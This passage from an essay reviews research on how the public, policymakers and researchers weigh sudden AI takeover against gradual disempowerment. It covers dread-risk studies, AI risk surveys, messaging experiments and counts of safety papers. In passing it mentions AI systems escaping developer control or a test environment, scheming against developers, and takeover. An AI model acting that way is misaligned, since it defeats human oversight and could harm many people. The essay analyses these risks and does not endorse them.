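Nuclear power is the usual example of a hazard that people fear because it could kill many at once. League members and students in *Rating the Risks* rated it the riskiest of the 30 items. When the researchers asked about deaths in a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter gave answers that implied at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people immediately and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. The researchers concluded that the potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its usual death toll.

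But this doesn't show that people think 10,000 deaths in a day are worse than 10,000 over a decade. They may have expected nuclear power to kill more people in total.

In the 2016 ratings, participants gave commercial aviation the highest score of all 30 items for killing many people at once (6.0 out of 7) and gave smoking one of the lower scores (2.4), yet they judged smoking much riskier (56 against 34). When Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine scales together to predict perceived risk, the scale for many deaths at once made no statistically clear difference. But with only 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales, their analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

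A cleaner test holds the number of deaths constant. Some analysts proposed that the social cost of an accident that kills *N* people is proportional to *N*^α, with α greater than 1. If α is 1.5, one accident that kills 100 people counts ten times as much as 100 accidents that kill one person each.

Slovic and colleagues doubted that any formula based only on deaths could work. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and reduced the use of reactors around the world. They suspected people had taken it as a sign that engineers did not understand the technology well enough to control it. So they asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. These ranged from accidents that revealed little about future risk, such as a bus skidding on ice, to ones that suggested more trouble ahead, such as a crash caused by badly designed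 steering in a new car model.

The women's ratings of suffering and grief followed the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worried they would be, how many people should hear about the accident and how much effort should go into preventing another depended instead on how much the accident revealed. In a second study, 78 students rated how far accidents that killed only one or two people would serve as warnings. Across hazards, these ratings closely matched how serious the students thought the accidents were, with a correlation of 0.94.

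Later experiments also failed to find the expected preference. In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (2010), Rheinberger gave laypeople and hazard experts choices between prospects with up to 100 possible deaths. Neither group gave extra weight to the large accidents.

So the evidence that people mind deaths more simply because they are sudden is weaker than the fame of the dread factor suggests. The warning effect is a better reason to expect attention to skew towards sudden AI scenarios. People would learn something alarming if an AI system escaped its developers' control for an afternoon, even if nobody got hurt. Falling wages and a growing reliance on automated advice produce few such events.

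### Slow trends and human extinction

Climate researchers have a similar problem, because a rise of a fraction of a degree per decade is hard to notice. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Dubey and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a graph of a town's winter temperatures over many years. Others saw whether the local lake had frozen each winter, a yes-or-no record of the same warming. Those who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.40 in experiments with 799 people. Follow-up experiments suggested that the yes-or-no record created an illusion of a sudden shift.

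This is the most direct evidence that apparent suddenness makes a trend seem more serious. But it concerns a harm that has already happened, and people might react differently to a forecast. A lake that no longer freezes is also easier to picture than a temperature, which could explain part of the effect.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States judge human extinction. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people thought extinction was the worst outcome. But fewer than a quarter thought the difference between losing 80% and losing everyone was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and losing 80%. Many philosophers think the first difference is far greater, because extinction also prevents every future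 generation from existing.

When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, the share who saw extinction as uniquely bad rose to nearly half. Schubert and his co-authors concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. If so, people may pay attention to a violent scenario but overlook much of what makes it bad, while a quiet scenario may leave them more room to think about the long term. The experiment did not test whether people thought sterilisation was worse than killing, so we can't infer that they would fear a quiet catastrophe more.

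### How the public rates AI risks

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) ran the largest survey of AI in this tradition, reported in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They compared how 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany, responded to 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The expert group was broad. Eleven of its members claimed only basic knowledge of AI, and half had worked in the field for five years or less.

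Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements, judging how likely each development was, how much personal risk it posed, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to 100. A likelihood score of −20 therefore means that people leaned towards thinking something would not happen, and it is not a probability.

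| Within ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Personal risk: experts | Personal risk: public | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 | −66.1 |
| supervises our private life | 61.1 | 55.6 | 64.7 | 67.1 | −50.6 |
| makes political decisions | 4.0 | −17.0 | 54.7 | 62.8 | −50.2 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 | −45.8 |
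| destroys many jobs | 56.5 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.7 | −33.5 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 | −43.4 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −21.6 | 25.9 | 17.6 | 39.8 | −43.5 |

In the public's ratings of personal risk, the most dramatic statement, the destruction of humanity, came 28th out of 71, below job losses, automated hiring and AI that knows people's secrets. Researchers at the University of Zurich similarly found that people worry more about present AI risks than about a threat to humanity, and existential risk was the weakest theme in the message tests of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025).

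Doubt that extinction would happen doesn't seem to explain why people gave it a low risk score. Across all 71 statements, the public's ratings of likelihood and risk were barely related, with a correlation of 0.15. And when people had to assume that a development would come true, they still rated the destruction of humanity as less negative than AI surveillance of private life. On the original six-point scale, where 1 was the most negative answer, extinction averaged about 2.4, so many people must have chosen something milder. Perhaps they didn't take the statement literally, or they were clicking quickly. The median respondent finished the whole survey in under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues describe the answers as quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements.

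The public thought the destruction of humanity was much less unlikely than the experts did. Films may not be the cause, because the public's average ratings were closer to the middle on most topics, and so would tend to be higher than the experts' on any statement the experts thought very unlikely. The gap was almost as large for loneliness, which is not a typical subject of disaster films. The expert averages are also rough, since only about 25 experts rated each statement.

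The overall pattern is more reliable. On average, experts rated risk lower than the public did (19 against 35) and usefulness higher (15 against −5). Perceived benefit had about three times as much influence as perceived risk on how positively experts viewed AI, and about twice as much among the public. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, used the same statements with 52 people from Germany and 60 from China. The Chinese participants gave risk and benefit about equal weight, so the German results may not hold elsewhere, though both groups were small and neither was representative.

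None of these surveys used the nine original scales, so they can't show whether dread explains how people see AI. They also didn't specify how fast anything would happen, so respondents had to assume a pace themselves. For example, humans could lose control of AI in an overnight coup or through 30 years of delegation.

### No experiment has varied the speed

No published experiment appears to vary the speed of an AI catastrophe while keeping everything else the same. The closest one is about job losses. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey experiment by Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang, in which Americans read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group saw no date. People who read about an imminent threat were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about a distant one. But Menon and Zhang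 varied when the change would arrive, not how long it would take, and either a slow decline or a sudden takeover could begin soon or decades from now.

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking studied 16 concerns about AI, including superintelligence and, as a separate item, ceding more and more control to AI systems. The two topics compared in a survey like this differ in much more than speed.

A proper test of whether speed matters would be easy to run. Everyone would read that AI systems end up making all important decisions and that humans can't reverse it, with the same cause and the same number of deaths. Half would read that this took a week and half that it took 30 years. The researchers could also vary intent at each speed, so that in half of the stories an AI system planned the change and in the other half nobody did. It would also be worth asking separately how likely people think the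 outcome is, how much they dread it and how much public money they would spend to prevent it, because a story might change one answer without changing the others.

### When suddenness makes a harm worse

Even if such an experiment found that people fear sudden catastrophes more, they might be right to, because a hospital that can treat ten injured people a day for a month can't treat 300 in one afternoon. In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) simulated populations and found that an event that killed many people at once reduced the population over time by more than a continuous risk that killed the same number. The difference was greatest when the victims were young, since some victims of a continuous risk may have children before they die.

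For AI, the most important difference is probably that people have time to notice a slow harm and stop it. Suppose that a sudden catastrophe does 100 units of harm in one day. A gradual one would also do 100 units if it ran its course, but spread evenly over ten years, at 10 units a year. After each year there is a 15% chance that people notice the harm and stop it for good, though they can't undo what has already happened. The first year's harm is certain, the second year's has a probability of 0.85, the third year's has a probability of 0.85², and so on. The expected harm is

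10 × (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + … + 0.85⁹) ≈ 54.

The sudden catastrophe is then almost twice as bad, so it is not a mistake to fear it more. If the yearly chance of correction is only 3%, the expected harm of the gradual catastrophe rises to about 88, and most of the difference disappears.

The chance of correction could fall over time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose the means to resist as economies and states stopped needing them. If the chance starts at 15% and halves every year, the expected harm is about 78. This is much closer to the 3% case than to the constant 15% case, because most of the chance to stop the decline comes in the first few years.

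Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios assume the decline will continue without interruption. He cites Krook, who expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy until people lose control of society. If the decline is irrevocable, the chance of correction is zero, and the gradual catastrophe does the full 100 units of harm in the numerical example. That is a strong assumption, since unions, courts and voters have often interrupted harmful trends. But that record may be a poor guide to a process that weakens all three.

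The chance of correcting a slow harm also depends partly on how much attention people pay to it. If the harm is dull and produces few alarming events, people may take longer to notice it, and more of the damage will happen before anyone acts. Yes-or-no records like the one for the frozen lake might help. For example, a government could publish each year whether it still collected more tax from wages than from AI companies' profits.

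## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Critics of AI companies often argue that talk of human extinction crowds out concern about the harms AI already causes. Unlike the complaint about sudden scenarios, this one is about future dangers versus present ones. But it relies on a similar assumption, that a dramatic danger can draw attention away from a duller one. Researchers have tested that assumption with messages about AI.

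### The distraction claim

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that fearmongering about existential risks is not constructive but serious discussion of actual risks is.

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender made the argument at greater length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft through automated management software. They call the companies' extinction warnings a manoeuvre that the public and regulators must not fall for, and say the companies' research reports misdirect regulators to imaginary scenarios. Bender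 was still making this case to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

The claim could mean that people worry less about wrongful arrests after hearing about extinction, or that regulators spend less time on wrongful arrests, however much they worry about them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* addresses the use of time. It advises policymakers, whose resources are limited, to spend most of their time on risks more urgent than extinction.

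### A finite pool of worry

The version about worry resembles an older idea from the psychologist Elke Weber, who suggested in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. Weber and another psychologist, Lorraine Whitmarsh, each later reported that the 2008 recession had displaced concern about climate change.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a stronger test of the idea, and both of them worked on pandemic studies that found little support for it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people rated climate change as just as serious as before. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. In the second survey,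 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% thought the opposite.

People did talk less about climate. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first months. Tweets about COVID made up only about 1.5% of the total, too few to explain the fall just by adding to the number of tweets. However, the earlier period included mass climate protests and the Australian wildfires, so some of the fall might have happened without the pandemic.

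Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that attention to climate change fell in the United States, Italy and China as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), reports that when a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to increase too. In tweets and news articles, attention to climate change and terrorism fell while attention to unemployment and the economy rose, presumably because the pandemic was also an economic crisis.

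*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence on whether one worry displaces another mixed, and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts. If attention is more limited than worry, extinction stories could draw attention away from wrongful arrests even if readers stay just as worried about both. Extinction stories could also bring more attention to wrongful arrests, as COVID-19 did for unemployment, because both topics involve AI.

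### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people worry less about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They took real news headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in content but not in style. One group read five items about existential risks, another five about immediate risks, and a third five about benefits. A control group read none.

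In Study 1, in February 2024, the researchers asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various harms, a measure they call capability. They then realised that people might be mixing up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies.

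The existential headlines made existential harms seem more credible, raising capability ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should also lower ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
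| Capability (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The *P*-values in brackets indicate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least this large. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant. The bracketed values include a correction for the number of tests, because 69 tests at that threshold would produce three or four false alarms on average.

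Six of the seven estimates are positive, whereas the distraction claim predicts negative ones, but only the first is statistically significant. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance. That fall is somewhat plausible, since a biased hiring program may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. It did not recur in Study 3, and the simple average of the two studies' estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale.

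Study 3 was larger but did not repeat Study 2 exactly. It had no British participants, and it asked people to rate every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one existential harm, one immediate harm and one benefit. The control group in Study 3 therefore read the full list of existential harms in the questionnaire. If reading that list also made immediate harms seem smaller, it would have hidden part of the headlines' effect. The headlines could still have modestly reduced the perceived impact of immediate harms, but there is no sign that people stopped believing in those harms.

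In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same, much as the German public rated extinction no worse than surveillance.

These experiments did not test whether takeover stories crowd out gradual scenarios. The immediate harms they covered, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, are already in the news, while gradual disempowerment is as speculative as a takeover. People who read about extinction might keep worrying about deepfakes they have seen but give less thought to a slow loss of human influence, which they may never have heard of. Or they might take all long-term risks from AI more seriously. To find out, researchers would have to show people a takeover story and then ask them about gradual loss of control.

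### Which messages move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* examined which messages would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025, Philip Trippenbach and his co-authors tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

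The method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages were persuasive. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be written about a theme. One mental health message, in which a user recalls an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole theme. That message was also the one written as a personal story, which fits the laboratory finding that vivid messages sometimes persuade less than plain ones.

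All four authors work in or near advocacy. Trippenbach and Isabella Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, and the others are at Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand stronger regulation, and they had already picked jobs and children as promising themes based on an earlier survey. But they take extinction seriously and say that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see that theme fail.

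A randomised trial in March 2026 reached a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with other harms, describes the trial, in which Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. It reports index scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for harms to relationships and 14 for extinction, the lowest. Since the top score is exactly 100, the index probably compares each harm with the most effective one, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people acted. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its funders.

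These results are evidence against the idea that the most dramatic danger always has the strongest effect on people. Trippenbach and his co-authors suggest three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations for AI. If the third is right, extinction is less vivid than it sounds because it feels remote. Extinction is also an outcome, not a story, so a reader unmoved by a sentence about it might still be gripped by the book's story about Sable.

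*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the political consultants Engagious, recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moving on to an AI model that escaped its test environment, and only then discussing future catastrophes. The advice is a plausible guess, because it comes from focus groups in which people were not randomly assigned to different orders.

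### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument can change minds more than a headline, at least among people who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

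Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

The 20-point jump in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one the second time, and 6 gave a lower one. The median moved so much because the ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide, and a few people changing their answers can move it into the next range.

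People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it. The experts may have already heard the arguments or taken the counterarguments more seriously, but ten people are too few to tell.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and half of them already put the risk at 40–60% or higher. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. About 180 people attended, and 40 filled in the first survey but not the second. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the results would overstate the effect.

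We also can't attribute the change to a sudden scenario in particular. The survey question covers any route to extinction or permanent disempowerment, so someone could have raised their estimate because the discussion made them think about a slow loss of control.

### From one message to months of attention

In a survey experiment, people read what the researchers give them and answer soon afterwards. Outside it, they choose what to read, forget much of it and may see the same warning many times. These forces could make the lasting effect much smaller or larger than the measured one. Suppose that a batch of headlines raises someone's concern by 0.25 points, that she sees a new batch every week, and that a fraction *r* of the effect survives from one week to the next. Right after each batch, the total increase approaches

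0.25 / (1 − *r*).

If half the effect remains after each week, the total levels off at 0.5 points. If 90% remains, it approaches 2.5 points, more than half the length of a five-point scale. Repeated headlines would presumably start to have less effect before the total got that high, but Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how quickly the effect fades or whether repetition weakens it.

Researchers can follow participants for weeks, as Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv did in an experiment described in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). They assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human manager or an "AI boss" and later asked them about the use of AI in public policy. The experience had made little difference to their views. Nobody appears to have run a similar study with stories about AI catastrophes.

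Search records cover years and come closer to measuring attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* presents Google data showing that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk, but stayed rare overall. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November barely affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. So a present harm can draw more public attention than extinction when it has a named victim and a date, which a slow loss of human influence lacks.

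The searches show what the public looked up, but Hanna and Bender also worry about regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results don't show whether talk of extinction affects political agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A survey of the public can't settle that, because officials and funders could neglect a harm that most people still worry about.

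## Counts of papers, risk lists and policy documents

The documents that officials and researchers write give some indication of what they spend their time on. Several teams have sorted hundreds or thousands of these documents by topic. None of the teams asked whether the catastrophe a document describes would be sudden or gradual, so we have to infer that from broader categories such as misaligned AI or job losses.

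### Lists of AI risks

The AI Risk Repository is a database of AI risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere have maintained since 2024. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. By the March 2026 version, they had found 74 such documents, which list 1,725 risks in total. They sorted the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

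The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. More than three-quarters include a risk from the domain of AI system safety, which includes AI takeover, but more than three-quarters also include one from the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes job losses and concentrated power. Only 7% mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact and may collude or set off one another's failures. Only two documents (3%) mention the welfare of AI systems.

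So the lists don't simply omit slow economic harms, but the domain is so broad that a framework mentioning only the electricity use of data centres would count as covering it. Gradual disempowerment has no subdomain of its own. Its parts fall under loss of human agency, inequality, competitive dynamics and several others, while an AI takeover fits mainly under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Someone using the 24 subdomains as a checklist could tick off every part of gradual disempowerment without considering what happens when the parts combine. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the database does not capture interactions between risks.

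They also recorded who causes each risk and whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, which they call intentional. About 23% of the risks involve people who cause harm intentionally. Fewer than 10% involve an AI system that does so, and about 20% involve one that causes harm unintentionally. The villains in these lists are therefore more often criminals and governments than scheming machines. (The database has a category for timing, but it concerns whether the risk arises before or after a system's release, not how fast the harm unfolds.)

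Risk lists are a weak measure of attention, because their writers are trying to be complete. A framework might spend a chapter on takeover and a sentence on wages, and each would count once. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents about a single category of risk from their database, which rules out papers like *Gradual Disempowerment* and any paper only about takeover. If a good story affects what people write about, we would expect the effect to be clearest in these excluded papers, because their writers chose one danger.

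### Laws and policies

The MIT researchers next applied their 24 subdomains to laws, regulations and standards from AGORA, an archive kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify more than 950 documents in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. According to CSET, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents.

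The least covered subdomains were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, and the "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", in which AI output undercuts people's work and skills. The most covered were governance failure, security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an expansion to more than 1,000 documents, in which the concentration of power and environmental harm were also among the five least covered subdomains.

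The high ranking of governance failure, a structural risk, is not reliable evidence against the idea that policymakers neglect such risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model classified documents in this category too poorly for the finding to be used. The model tended to count documents as covering the risk whenever they contained language about governance, and laws consist mostly of such language. For example, a bill that creates an AI inspectorate could be counted even if it doesn't address the danger that inspectorates fail.

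Without that category, the bottom of the ranking looks more like what Kasirzadeh and others would predict. Few documents cover the devaluation of human effort or the concentration of power well, and both are central to gradual disempowerment. However, the category that includes takeover is not in the top five. The top five does include security, robustness, privacy and transparency, which are hard to tell vivid stories about.

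The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is, whether technical or legal tools exist for it, and how easily it fits established regulatory concepts. Legislators had worked on privacy for decades before they had to consider chatbots. It is much less clear which law or committee would deal with a general decline in the value of human skill. US government bodies proposed most of the documents in the archive, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

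### What safety researchers publish

Counts of research papers come closer to measuring how much work goes into a risk. An early count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving the use of human feedback in training, and 24% were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. None were about multi-agent safety or about controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers, although the control problem comes directly from the takeover story.

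Delaney and colleagues attributed the pattern to the companies' incentives, which they divided into reputation, regulation and usefulness. Human feedback is the clearest case, because researchers developed it as a safety technique and it also made chatbots more helpful to paying customers. Multi-agent safety offered the companies much less, and they predicted slow progress there unless governments, philanthropists or academics supported it. The count included only technical work on building safe systems, so it would have excluded a paper about wages or tax revenue.

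Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, took a broader view. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in everyday use, such as medical errors, misinformation and persuasion. These appeared in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. (The percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of the safety papers alone.)

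Only 22 papers dealt with AI systems' effects on people's behaviour, and none of those covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. Character.AI was already facing lawsuits over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, but even a harm this vivid had produced no research in this sample. Some research may still have been under way, and the keyword search may have missed papers that used other words.

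*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is the largest and most recent count. It used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Silva wanted to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race at all. The count also gives the main topic of every safety paper.

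| Main topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| Policy, governance, strategy and forecasting | 27 | 1.2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 0.9% |
| All other topics | 527 | 24.2% |

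Safety papers grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of the total.

### Following the measurements

AI systems that scheme against their developers or help to build biological weapons make good stories, but they are near the bottom of this table, next to multi-agent safety and governance. This suggests that good stories do not determine what researchers work on. In all the popular topics, a researcher can run an experiment on a model and get a number. In red-teaming, for example, she can write a set of attacks, count how many succeed and compare the result with earlier attacks. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, which a computer can calculate without human judges. About 1% study people, and fewer than 1% use evidence from deployed systems.

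Other researchers have noticed the same pressure. Strauss and colleagues point out that someone has to label every item in a benchmark in advance, which limits tests to what researchers "already know how to measure". Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models and is well suited to publishable papers.

Gradual disempowerment is badly suited to this kind of work. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model will lie, but not whether a government will stop listening to its citizens once it no longer needs their taxes. Studying that would take years of data on employment, public revenue and political influence, and there is no second society to serve as a control group. The measurability explanation therefore predicts a shortage of work on structural risks, just as the vividness explanation does, but it leads to different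 practical advice. If measurability is the main obstacle, a good dataset on how much firms and governments delegate to AI could help research much more than a more gripping story about disempowerment.

Silva counted only papers from the main tracks of conferences, leaving out preprints, workshops and company reports. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that the newest safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts, so the count of 28 papers on the most dramatic topics probably understates how much work exists.

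A paper's topic is also weak evidence of the scenario its authors had in mind. Someone may study interpretability to catch a system like Sable before it acts. Strauss and colleagues believe something like this happened on a large scale. They trace alignment and evaluation research to a philosophy concerned with unlikely but catastrophic futures, and say that this outlook, along with commercial incentives, has steered the companies' work. Both explanations would be right if takeover stories drew people into the field, where they then chose the problems that gave them results.

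Measurability can't explain everything in the table, either. Researchers can put several AI agents into a simulated market and measure how often they collude, but only 19 papers had multi-agent safety as their main topic. Perhaps companies see little commercial use for such experiments, as Delaney and colleagues suggested.

Counting papers also exaggerates differences in effort. Suppose ten researchers work on red-teaming and publish two papers each a year, while ten others work on structural risks and each take four years to finish a paper. The first group will produce 20 papers a year and the second 2.5. A count would show eight times as much work on red-teaming, though the groups are the same size. Figures on spending would avoid this problem.

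### Between safety and ethics

Research on slow harms may also be hard to find because it belongs to another field. Silva put each paper in a single class, and generally classed work on harms to people and groups as ethics. Even among the 4,226 ethics papers, though, only 58 are mainly about labour, including the people who label data for AI companies, and 33 are about environmental and societal impact.

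Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared AI ethics and AI safety research, using 1,775 papers from ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints. They found that ethics papers are mostly about injustice and harms people already experience, while safety papers are about anticipating dangers from more capable systems. Words referring to catastrophic risk appeared only in the safety papers. Near-term effects on working conditions came up much more in the ethics papers.

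Gradual disempowerment has the subject matter of AI ethics and the stakes of AI safety. An ethics reviewer may find it too speculative, and a safety reviewer may object that it lacks an experiment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read the full texts, checked a sample of its judgements themselves, and classed 95.4% of the papers as not engaging with the other field in any depth. They warn that important issues can be neglected because they lie where the fields meet. Gradual scenarios could get too little research for this reason even if nobody finds them boring, though the finding doesn't prove that this has happened.

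### Incidents that reach the news

Other counts cover harms that have already occurred. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a tracker that sorts reported incidents by type of risk. Its *Repository Update* (2025) describes two risk lists that researchers built from incidents, one using 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI and the other using 135 incidents involving chatbots and similar systems.

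These collections depend heavily on what journalists choose to report. Strauss and colleagues note that companies keep detailed records of how people use their systems but rarely share them, so outsiders are left to study incidents after they reach the press. The resulting bias can be large. In a hypothetical case, suppose chatbots contribute to 100 deaths and newspapers report half of them, while hiring software unfairly rejects 100,000 applicants and newspapers report one case in 10,000. A database compiled from the news would contain 50 deaths and 10 rejections, although the rejections were a thousand times as common.

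Newspaper coverage is a poor record of how often AI harms occur, though it might be a reasonable record of what the public should worry about, since a death is far worse than a lost job offer. Anyone who builds a list of risks from it will favor cases with a victim and a date, as newspapers do. Such a list will underrepresent gradual scenarios most, because a slow trend may never produce an incident.

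## Expert surveys of which AI scenarios are likely and severe

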